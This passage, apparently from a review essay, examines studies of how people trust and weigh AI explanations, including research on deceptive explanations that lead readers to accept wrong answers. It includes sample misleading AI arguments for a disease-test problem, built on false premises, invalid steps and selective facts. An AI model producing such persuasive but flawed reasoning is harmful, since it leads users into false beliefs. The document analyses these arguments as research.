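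Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones and a third saw real ones. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. In principle, this design separates a cue from content very well, because an empty explanation has the form of an explanation without the substance. But with only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference between the empty and real explanations. It also measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

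A larger and more recent experiment found little sign of the heuristic. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 American Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel on the same page. About half also saw a section headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained why the assistant had produced its output. If people take an explanation as a sign of competence, this group should have rated the assistant as more intelligent. The standardized effect on perceived intelligence was −0.02 (p = .77), and the effect on perceived ability was 0.03. People who saw the explanation rated the assistant as slightly more concerned for their interests (0.15), but that effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

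A quarter of the people who saw the explanation later said that the assistant hadn't given one. They couldn't have applied a heuristic about explanations to one they didn't notice, so the experiment probably understates the effect on people who did. But three quarters did notice it, so a strong heuristic should still have had a detectable effect among them. Showing three functions instead of one also didn't reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent, although people recognized that it could do more, especially if they knew more about AI.

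The experiment added a section and its content together, so a positive result would not have shown which one was responsible. The null result suggests that neither had much effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed. But participants did not use the assistant to make decisions, so an explanation might still lead people to accept a wrong answer without making the AI seem smarter.

The results of the two AI experiments may also differ because people's heuristics have changed. People learn heuristics from experience, and in 2019 few programs explained their answers. Chatbots now give reasons for almost everything, so people may have stopped treating reasons as a sign of competence.

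### Do people think about the reasons?

Someone who thinks about an explanation should learn something from it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) therefore used learning to test whether people were thinking about an AI's explanations or just taking its answers.

Participants compared pictures of two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first question measured what the participant already knew. The second came with some form of help. The third, with different meals, measured whether the participant had learned the fact.

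The researchers compared a simulated AI with two kinds of feedback, which participants received only after answering. One was just "Correct" or "Not quite", and the other added a one-line explanation. The AI gave the same explanations before the participant's final answer. The table shows the average learning in each experiment as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who rose from 50% correct to 75% would score 0.5.

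| What the AI provided | Learning with the AI | Learning with explanations as feedback | Learning with only "Correct" or "Not quite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An answer and an explanation** | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| **An answer and an explanation, after the participant's own first answer** | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| **An explanation without an answer** | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But when the AI gave an answer as well as an explanation, people learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right, and significantly less than they did from the same explanations given as feedback. The explanations were only a sentence long, and people could learn from them. The most likely reason they didn't when the AI also gave an answer is that they accepted the answer and gave the explanation little thought, much as Ruth did. When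 the AI left out the answer, people had to use the explanation to reach one, and they learned from it. A replication found the same.

The second row is more surprising, because answering first didn't produce any extra learning. Earlier work had found that people overrely on AI less if they answer first, and Gajos and Mamykina expected answering first to make people think harder about the AI's reasons. They suggest that people who answer first may instead reflect more on their own knowledge and stick to their own judgement, without considering the AI's reasons any more carefully. A fall in overreliance is therefore not good evidence that people have started weighing explanations.

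This design doesn't separate a source cue from content, because it varies neither the AI's reputation nor the quality of its reasons. It does measure whether people absorbed the content at all, which is almost as useful. The main weakness is that each row of the table comes from a different experiment with different participants. The screens also differed, with arrows pointing to the answer in the first two experiments and to the explanation in the third. When shown an explanation without an answer, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26), so removing the answer doesn't make everyone think equally hard.

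The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments couldn't measure overreliance. They also predate widespread use of chatbots. In the 2026 nurse-scheduling experiment, people did look at the explanations. Together, the two findings suggest that people often see an explanation without benefiting much from it.

### What explanations add to a bare prediction

An explanation can make people follow an AI more often even if it teaches them nothing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Each saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, now an old model, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone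 made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03), but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. Discernment therefore seems to have fallen, but this result needs to be replicated.

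Both readers who respond only to cues and readers who weigh the reasons would produce this pattern. GPT-4o's reasoning could be sound even when its prediction was wrong. For example, a student who seldom studies is likely to fail, but some such students pass. The reasons for predicting failure are just as good in those cases, so a careful reader would make the wrong prediction too. Comparing a neutral explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of cues from that of content either, because the explanation adds both fluent text and reasons. It also adds a delay, since it appeared word by word and people couldn't answer until it had finished.

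People don't always act on an explanation they find convincing. The same paper cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people found written narratives more convincing than technical explanations in at least 90% of cases. The narratives helped people understand the model's reasoning but didn't change how often they agreed with the model.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose that explanations help and harm people at the same time. In March 2025, they had 200 people judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. They altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate, which describes the model's calculation but doesn't give a rationale. On average, people switched from a right answer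 to a wrong one about once in the twelve tasks and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to explain the harmful switches:

- Seeing explanations made the AI seem more transparent.
- People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Through these two judgements, transparency went with more harmful switches (0.21 through trust in its competence and 0.22 through responsibility).
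- Among people with the same levels of trust and the same view of responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.26, p = .045).
- Together these effects come to 0.17, so greater perceived transparency went with more harmful switches overall.

This experiment is weak evidence that explanations both inform and reassure, though the idea is plausible. The researchers randomized only whether people saw explanations, and seeing them correlated at only 0.105 with harmful switches, which could easily be chance among 200 people. The rest of the model consists of correlations between people's behaviour and the ratings they gave after the last car. Someone who had followed the AI a lot might have decided afterwards that it must be competent.

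The beneficial effect is especially fragile because ratings of transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.77). Without controls for trust and responsibility, higher transparency ratings are associated with *more* harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how people processed the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the content of the explanations or treated them as a cue.

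### Confidence, detail and length

Researchers can isolate style more cleanly by rewriting the same reasons in different words. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this with 304 people in the United States in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Participants rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI's response. A language model wrote three versions of each response: one with hedges such as "might", one with confident words such as "undoubtedly", and a neutral one with neither.

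On a scale where 100 is the largest possible shift, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones roughly doubled the odds of someone changing sides, while emphatic ones showed no such advantage. Tone made the most difference to people who were unsure at first.

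The facts stayed the same, so these are effects of style. The neutral tone, which was the model's default, was the most persuasive of the three. If people followed the simple rule that confident speakers are right, "undoubtedly" should have worked best. People may discount language that sounds like overselling.

Even so, if a speaker hedges more when they are less likely to be right, a careful reader should take the hedges into account. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had added hedges to correct answers. The AI was always correct in the factual tasks, so the experiment showed how tone affects acceptance of true answers, but not of wrong ones.

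Wu and colleagues also varied the amount of detail, and more detailed responses changed more minds. This comparison can't separate the effect of a cue from the effect of content, because the detailed responses contained additional facts, citations and statistics. They would have been more persuasive both to a reader who was impressed by the number of citations and to one who carefully considered each of them.

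After each response, participants had to indicate which side the AI had taken, and they were wrong in 9.8% of cases. This is more direct evidence of careless reading, because people who misidentify an AI's position can hardly have weighed its reasons properly. The error was about equally common across all tones and levels of detail, so it doesn't explain why some responses were more persuasive than others.

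The effect of length is also ambiguous, because a longer explanation may contain more reasons. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. This nearly isolates length as a cue, but ruling out an effect of extra reasons would require a comparison with explanations lengthened only by padding.

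Steyvers and colleagues also adjusted the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers who are misled by tone can evidently also benefit from it when it is informative.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* predicted that people would follow the AI more as its explanations became more persuasive. In the experiment, people who saw extremely persuasive explanations followed the AI no more than people who saw neutral ones, and they took much longer to decide. The exaggerated and manipulative wording may have made them suspicious.

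### Trust in wrong answers

Few of these experiments directly compare explanations of right and wrong answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) made this comparison in *When AI Persuades*, where 205 people rated their trust in AI answers with either ordinary or misleading explanations. They trusted both nearly equally, even though the answers with misleading explanations were wrong.

People trusted wrong answers most when the explanations resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics, a kind of reasoning that suited the subject, and a neutral tone rather than a more obviously persuasive one. They trusted explanations much less when the style didn't suit the subject.

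Misplaced trust was also more common in some situations and groups:

- It was higher on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.
- It was higher in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law, perhaps because people can check a line of reasoning themselves but have to look up a fact.
- Younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were more susceptible. Older and highly educated participants relied more on their own knowledge.

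Most participants seem to have weighed the explanations, even though people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. They based their trust on the explanation, rather than on the AI or the facts of the question. Their trust in each answer also depended mainly on the explanation that came with it and hardly at all on the previous ones. Someone like Ruth, who relies on the AI's record, would have given more weight to what came before. These participants may have been responding to the style of each explanation, or read it and missed what was wrong.

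The experiment can't show whether people responded to a cue or to the content, because the answer and its explanation changed together. Varying the type of evidence doesn't separate the two either, since a statistic can serve as both. The effect of difficulty is also ambiguous, since people who can't judge an argument may rely on cues or may fail to see the flaw.

### Who seems to be speaking

Unlike these experiments, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) varied the apparent source separately from the writing. The study involved 285 American adults and eight financial decisions. For each decision, the researchers prepared the same recommendation in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and main reasons the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw no label and some saw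 a false one. For example, advice in a planner's style might be labelled as the AI's.

Style had a broader influence than the label. Calling the source an expert made it seem more knowledgeable, but people's opinions of the message, and of whether it was safe to follow, depended more on how it was written. They preferred the planner's style even when they saw no labels. Style and label mostly didn't change each other's effects, so an AI that writes like a financial planner would probably keep much of the benefit of that style even if everyone knew it was an AI.

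This experiment separates source, style and content better than any other recent one, but not completely, because the researchers changed how the reasoning was organized as well as the tone. A planner's habit of setting out trade-offs might help careful readers, in addition to impressing careless ones.

Style, label and the type of decision together explained only about 10% to 15% of the differences in perceived quality, trust and intention to follow the advice. Adding people's more specific judgements, such as those of the message and the source's knowledge, raised this to between 69% and 83%. That increase overstates the influence of these judgements, because someone who likes a piece of advice tends to rate it highly on everything.

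Participants also judged advice for a fictional person and didn't have to act on it. The recommendation was the same in every style. The experiment therefore shows what makes advice appealing, but it is only indirect evidence of what would make people accept bad advice. Adding a version with a noticeable flaw would make it a good test of the route.

### When following the source is reasonable

Accepting an answer without weighing the reasons can be sensible. Liao and Sundar point out that people can't examine everything closely, and that many heuristics rest on experience and generally improve people's judgements. They distinguish these *founded* heuristics from *unfounded* ones, which have little evidence behind them or seldom hold.

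Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone who always follows it gets 90 right, despite having a discernment of zero. Someone else weighs the reasons, and accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Her discernment is excellent, at 50 percentage points. But she gets 81 questions right by accepting right answers and 6 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 87, which is three fewer than if she had always followed the AI.

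This is because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Weighing the reasons helps the reader only if she rejects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones, and her rate is only six times as high (60% against 10%). The ratio she needs rises with the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, like GPT-4o in the prediction experiment, the same reader would get 81 of 100 questions right, while someone who always followed the AI would get 70.

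A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't prove poor judgement. Gajos and Mamykina told participants that the AI was right most of the time, and it was always right. Accepting its answers was a good way to get the questions right, even if people learned little from it. The AI in the car experiment was no more accurate than a coin toss, so people had nothing to gain by following it, but this was hard to discover because they received no feedback on their answers.

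Ruth can partly defend herself in the same way. Her rule is well founded if the AI's good record includes questions like the disease test. If she has mostly used it to write emails and plan meals, its record is little evidence of how well it handles probability. She may also overestimate the record, because she counted every wrong answer she accepted and never discovered as a success. The calculation above also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, but a wrong belief about a disease could matter more than dozens of right answers about meals.

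Leo's rule is much harder to defend. A feature of an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right change by this factor:

P(feature | right answer) / P(feature | wrong answer)

If an AI gives numbered steps with every answer, both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. The steps might contain good reasons, but their presence alone should not change Leo's confidence. Nor should a confident tone, unless the AI sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right, as it did after Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording.

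Liao and Sundar recommend that companies use cues that are expensive to produce, such as independent audits and certification, because these are harder for an untrustworthy system to imitate. A fluent explanation doesn't offer this protection because a language model can write one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

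## Acceptance after weighing a flawed argument

Priya read all three steps of the disease test, thought about them and accepted the answer of 90%. If many people are like her, asking them to pay more attention to an AI's reasons will do little to reduce overreliance, because they already consider the reasons and find them convincing.

In both dual-process models, people can accept a flawed argument after weighing it. The central route requires them to think about the argument, but the argument doesn't have to be sound, so careful reading protects people only from flaws they can detect.

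Reading an AI's reasons can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Suppose people who skip the reasons accept the answer 60% of the time, because they trust the AI somewhat. People who read the reasons and find no flaw accept it 80% of the time, because the reasons make them more confident. People who find the flaw never accept it. If a fifth of readers can find the flaw, 64% of readers accept the answer (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 60% of people who skip the reasons. If two fifths can find it, the figure falls to 48%. With these invented rates, reading the reasons reduces overreliance only if more than a quarter of readers can find the flaw. Other rates would give a different threshold, but there will be one whenever sound-looking reasons increase confidence.

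### False premises, invalid steps and selective facts

If an argument's premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true. An argument for a wrong answer must therefore contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Often the step fails because the AI has left out relevant facts. This kind of invalid step needs a separate check, because the reader has to look for facts that aren't on the page.

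An AI could argue for roughly 90% in the disease test with any of these flaws.

| Flaw | What the AI might write | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| **False premise** | Half the people who take the test have the disease. It detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 9% of the others, so a positive result means a 91% chance of disease. | Compare each figure with the question, which puts the disease at 1%. |
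| **Invalid step** | The test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 9% of healthy people. A positive result therefore almost always comes from a real case. | Ask whether the reasons could be true and the conclusion false. If nobody had the disease, the test could still have the same two rates, and every positive result would be false. |
| **Selective facts** | The test gives the right result for 91% of the people who take it, and a positive result is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. | Look for relevant facts that the AI left out, such as the 1%. |

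The arithmetic in the first row is correct, so someone who checked only the reasoning would miss the error. Priya would probably catch it, because she compares the AI's figures with the question. In the last row, both statements are true. The AI doesn't need to state the conclusion, since many readers will infer "91% likely to be sick" from "right for 91% of people".

The original answer contains both an omission and an invalid step. Priya's checks addressed neither problem, and Tomas noticed only the omission.

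Omissions are unusually easy to catch in the disease test because the question supplies three numbers and the AI uses only two. Someone who asks an AI about their own test result has no list of numbers to check the answer against. To notice the omission, they would already have to know that the frequency of the disease matters, and people who know that are unlikely to need the AI's explanation.

The boundaries between these flaws aren't sharp. If a reader assumes that sick and healthy people are equally common, the original argument becomes almost valid (the answer would be 91%) but gains a false premise. Whether an argument counts as invalid can therefore depend on which unstated assumptions a judge reads into it, which complicates experiments that compare valid and invalid explanations.

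Looking up the facts doesn't always help either. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI arguing that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI correctly points out that manufacturers use lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography, but there is no evidence that either process produces significant emissions. Someone who looked up the two terms would find that they are real and might trust the argument more.

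In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and understandable, and it has utility if it helps people achieve what they want, such as a more accurate decision. Priya finds the three steps for 90% highly plausible, but they have no utility for her.

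### Wrong labels with and without reasons

Danry and colleagues tested how much a wrong explanation adds to the effect of a wrong answer. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation of a sentence or two. About half of the feedback was wrong.

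In the experiment, 589 people rated news headlines and 610 rated trivia. The published paper concentrates on the headlines, while the team's preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports both. (The preprint gives the total as 1,192, although the two groups add up to 1,199.)

The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. For every statement, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", which produced one explanation for the right label and one for the wrong label. They call the explanations for the wrong label "deceptive", although GPT-3 was only completing the sentence it received. They also filtered the explanations for relevance and repetition, so participants saw some of the better ones.

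The table shows people's average belief after the feedback, calculated from the coefficients in the published regression.

| | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False headlines** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headlines** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| **False trivia** | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| **True trivia** | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

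For headlines, adding an explanation to a wrong label moved belief a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction, whether the headline was true or false. With wrong labels alone, people still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones (2.61 against 2.39), but adding wrong explanations made the false headlines more believable than the true ones (2.64 against 2.36).

The paper's text gives larger figures. For example, it reports that explanations lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72. But this number is an interaction term, and readers have to add it to several other coefficients to get the overall change in belief in true headlines, which is 0.25.

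Most of the increase in false belief came from the label alone. Belief in false headlines was 0.71 higher after a wrong label than after a right one, and the explanation added another 0.25. On trivia, explanations added almost nothing, and the preprint found no significant effect. A "TRUE" label without an explanation was enough to make false trivia more believable than true trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because little depends on it. They also found that people considered themselves less knowledgeable about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so participants may have known nothing that contradicted the label.

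Much of the acceptance in this experiment therefore looks like Ruth's, because a bare label gave people nothing to weigh. The additional effect on headlines could come from people like Priya, but as in the experiment with GPT-4o's predictions, we can't distinguish them from people like Leo by comparing explanations with bare labels. If people had read like Leo and taken length as a sign of quality, longer explanations should have been more persuasive. Instead, when GPT-3 argued that a true headline was false, each additional word went with slightly *higher* belief in the headline (0.03 points, p = .004), so longer explanations misled people less. On false headlines, length made no measurable difference. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and they didn't vary length experimentally.

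Both titles also make the claim that deceptive explanations change minds more than honest ones. People moved their ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average after an honest explanation and by 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. (The published table labels these two columns as headlines and trivia, but its counts of ratings match the numbers of false and true headlines.)

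This isn't good evidence that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. People who already doubt a false headline can't lower their belief much further when an AI calls it false, but they can raise it a lot when the AI calls it true. A fair comparison of the arguments would need statements that people initially rate near the middle of the scale.

### Do people notice when the reasons don't support the answer?

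The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. They counted an explanation as valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true. A valid explanation for a wrong label must therefore contain a false premise, so the classification roughly separates two of the flaws in the disease test.

The study's main finding is that invalid explanations were less convincing. The regression coefficients imply an average belief in false headlines of 2.58 after a valid deceptive explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one. The corresponding interaction coefficient is −0.35 (p = .02). For true headlines, validity made practically no difference (2.48 against 2.46). The preprint's text mistakenly states that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, despite the negative coefficient. The published version corrects this.

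The evidence for this finding is much weaker than the p-value suggests. If the finding is right, at least some people were thinking about the connection between the reasons and the label. Danry and colleagues conclude that lessons in logic could make people more resistant to misinformation.

The 2.58 and the 2.35 can't both describe people who saw explanations. Those people's average belief in false headlines after deceptive explanations was 2.64, and an average can't be higher than the averages of both groups it combines. The published text restricts this analysis to ratings made with explanations, but the table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, including those from people who saw only labels. Those people had no explanation whose logic they could react to, so the real difference might be larger or smaller than 0.23.

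No headline was also shown with both a valid and an invalid explanation. The preprint's stimulus list contains 11 false headlines, four with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one. "Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete facebook" had a valid explanation, and "Biden Admin Begs Trump for Nuclear Command Codes" had an invalid one. People may have found the second headline less believable for reasons unrelated to logic. With so few headlines, one or two strange ones could produce the whole effect.

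The classification itself is debatable too. To support the claim about Facebook, GPT-3 wrote that Musk had offered to buy the company. The researchers counted this as valid, although it doesn't mention deleting anything. To support the false headline "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize", it wrote that Fauci "was honored" for his research into HIV and for encouraging international collaboration. They counted that as invalid, presumably because the honour could have been a different one. A reader who sees those words under that headline will naturally assume that the honour is the prize, and the argument then becomes valid with a false premise. (A more obvious slip appears in a figure in the preprint, which gives "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and the information that it is bright orange as the deceptive explanation. Flight recorders are orange, and the full stimulus list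 has the item the right way round.)

How well an explanation seems to support its label may predict belief better than formal validity does. For the preprint, the researchers had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that each premise was true and that it supported the label. As estimated support rose, false headlines became more believable (1.26 points across the full scale, p < .001), and true headlines became less believable in the same way. The estimated truth of the premises had no significant effect. This fits Priya, who was satisfied once the conclusion seemed to follow. But the scores came from GPT-4 rather than the readers, so the result shows at most which explanations GPT-4 rated as likely to convince people.

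At best, teaching people logic would solve only part of the problem. Someone who has learned to reject invalid steps will still accept a valid argument with a false premise, and in this experiment such arguments were more convincing than invalid ones.

### Trust, knowledge and reflection

Danry and colleagues also asked which people were easiest to mislead. They measured trust in the AI, how much people thought they knew about each topic, and cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. The table shows how many points belief in false headlines changed with a one standard deviation increase in each measure when the AI's label was wrong. These figures are again calculated from the published coefficients.

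| | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the AI** | +0.32 | +0.35 |
| **Self-rated knowledge** | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| **Cognitive reflection** | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The table shows that people who trusted the AI more were more easily misled, and by about the same amount with an explanation as without one. Trust therefore still mattered when people had reasons to consider, although the paper correctly reports that it did not significantly change the *additional* effect of explanations.

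If explanations had led people to judge the AI's arguments instead of the AI itself, trust should have mattered less to those who received explanations, but it mattered just as much. Explanations and trust may have had separate effects that added together, as in the additivity Chaiken describes, or trust may have made people read the explanations more favorably. People may also have hardly read them. However, participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had found themselves agreeing with it.

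Deceptive explanations of false headlines seem to have removed most of the protection that people who felt knowledgeable had against a wrong label given without an explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that such people might be *more* susceptible to these explanations, citing a significant coefficient of 0.18 (p = .02). But that coefficient is another interaction, and once the other terms are included, people who felt knowledgeable were still very slightly less likely to believe the false headlines.

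One possible reason is that people who know something about a topic can recall facts that contradict a label given without an explanation, while an explanation gives them reasons to weigh against those facts. Another is that the explanation itself made people feel more knowledgeable. People rated their knowledge after they had rated the headline and seen the AI's feedback, so someone who had just read a convincing falsehood about vaccines might have felt better informed about them. That would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge had no effect.

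The estimates for cognitive reflection are the same as those for knowledge, but none of the relevant interactions was significant. The researchers suggest that an AI presented as a fact-checker may override people's tendency to reflect. Another possible explanation is that they measured reflection with only three questions, which give only a rough measure of differences among the 589 participants. The experiment doesn't show whether reflective people resist bad explanations.

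### Contradictions and sources

GPT-3 is many generations old, and its explanations often read oddly. Kim and colleagues used explanations from newer systems, mainly GPT-4o, so their work gives a better idea of which flaws people catch.

In an initial study, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

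People then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The numbers are small, but the heuristic-systematic model would predict this pattern if more text brings readers closer to the confidence they want without helping them spot mistakes.

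People who caught a wrong answer usually relied on a specific piece of information. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first judged the answer to be correct, then looked at the sources and found the error. Because the error was a false premise, the answer would have been wrong even with flawless doubling, and reading the explanation more closely would not have exposed it.

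Readers could spot another error without outside knowledge, because ChatGPT contradicted itself. It stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted twice.

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from an invented AI called Theta to eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half the answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources. They found that:

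- Explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers and also with wrong ones.
- Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers, though less so than explanations did, and *less* likely to agree with wrong ones.
- Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contained contradictions. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent, and also less often than when there was no explanation.

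Kim and colleagues note that in 2023, Si and colleagues reached similar conclusions about explanations and contradictions in a fact-checking experiment with 16 people per condition. The larger experiment supports that earlier result with a newer model.

The contradictions are the best evidence here that people read and think about the reasons. A contradictory explanation is still fluent text from the same AI, so someone swayed by the mere presence of an explanation should accept it as readily as a consistent one. But the researchers used contradictions that happened to occur rather than planting them, so, as with the headlines, the contradictory explanations belonged to particular questions. There were only three such questions, and people might have doubted those wrong answers anyway.

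The choice of questions affects the first finding too. To make sure that people needed the AI, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so most people leaned towards the wrong one to begin with, and when Theta was wrong, it often gave the answer they already favoured. The results therefore probably overstate how often the AI persuaded people to accept a wrong answer, although this doesn't account for why they agreed with it more when there was an explanation.

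### What checking the facts can and can't catch

A list of sources could act as a cue that increases agreement with wrong answers, because an answer with references looks more trustworthy. *Show me the evidence* reports a question-answering experiment in which listed sources were associated with less overreliance, although people opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. It suggests that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. But a credible link beneath a wrong answer should make that answer more convincing. If overreliance fell, some people must have learned something that contradicted the AI, and they were probably the ones who opened the links.

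Kim and colleagues asked factual questions, and a wrong answer to one usually contains or implies a false premise. Checking sources is a good way to catch that kind of mistake. For example, someone who looks up the populations of Brazil and South America will find that Brazil has about 48% of the continent's people.

Links to sources may be much less useful against an invalid step, because checking an argument's premises and finding them true can make it more convincing. In the disease test, the AI could link to the manufacturer's data sheet, which would confirm that the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. After reading it, Priya might become more certain of the AI's wrong conclusion that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease.

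To guard against selective facts, a reader needs information that the AI didn't select. *Show me the evidence* tested something close to this by having 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each verdict, they could open the two documents the AI had relied on. One group saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, which could point out, for instance, that the two documents disagreed. A third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, restated in words.

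People named the documents as the most useful source of information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. One would hope for this from someone weighing an argument, and the sufficiency principle also predicts it, since people have little reason to look further when an explanation seems adequate. Priya would have seen nothing wrong with the three steps, so she might never have opened the documents.

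People who trusted the AI more, and so were more likely to be misled, relied less on the documents that could have corrected them, although this is only a correlation.

The setting favoured careful reading, since the documents were one click away and people had up to five minutes for each claim. In early trials, some participants had concentrated on the documents so much that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task. People now decided whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research", rather than whether the claim was true. Choosing to do more research takes no extra time in an experiment, but it does in ordinary life, where many people would settle for the explanation. The AI had also based its conclusion on the same two documents, so checking them would not have revealed information missing from both.

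Two-sided explanations are another way to deal with omissions. The AI argues both for and against a claim, so the reader sees considerations that a one-sided case leaves out. Si and colleagues tried this in their fact-checking experiment, and *Show me the evidence* describes such contrastive information as a way to help people think more critically about an AI's verdicts.

In the disease test, an argument for 9% would have to mention the 990 healthy people, which is what Priya needed. But she would still have to decide which of two fluent arguments was better. Two-sided explanations would also give people reasons to reject right answers, so an experiment on them has to measure discernment as well as overreliance.

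### Is spotting a flaw just another shortcut?

People who reject answers with contradictory explanations may be weighing the arguments, or they may be reacting as they would to a spelling mistake, applying a rule such as "careless texts are unreliable" without considering whether the mistake matters. Kim and colleagues themselves describe inconsistencies as cues of unreliability. If so, the experiment shows only that people use negative cues as well as positive ones.

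A reader has to understand both statements to notice that "Paris has hosted more often" conflicts with "both have hosted twice," so the comparison with spelling isn't quite fair.

A reader who notices a flaw in an answer may treat it as a cue about the source or as a reason to examine the argument. Kim and colleagues observed both responses. One participant noticed that ChatGPT was giving inconsistent answers and said, "I don't trust it as much," which is a judgement about the source. Another noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and arrived at the right answer.

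An experiment could separate these responses by varying where the contradiction occurs. In one version of the disease-test problem, the AI might give two different years for when the test was invented, which doesn't affect the answer. In another, it might give two different false-alarm rates. If both versions lowered acceptance equally, people would be using contradictions as a cue. If the false-alarm rates had a bigger effect, people would be considering what the answer depends on.

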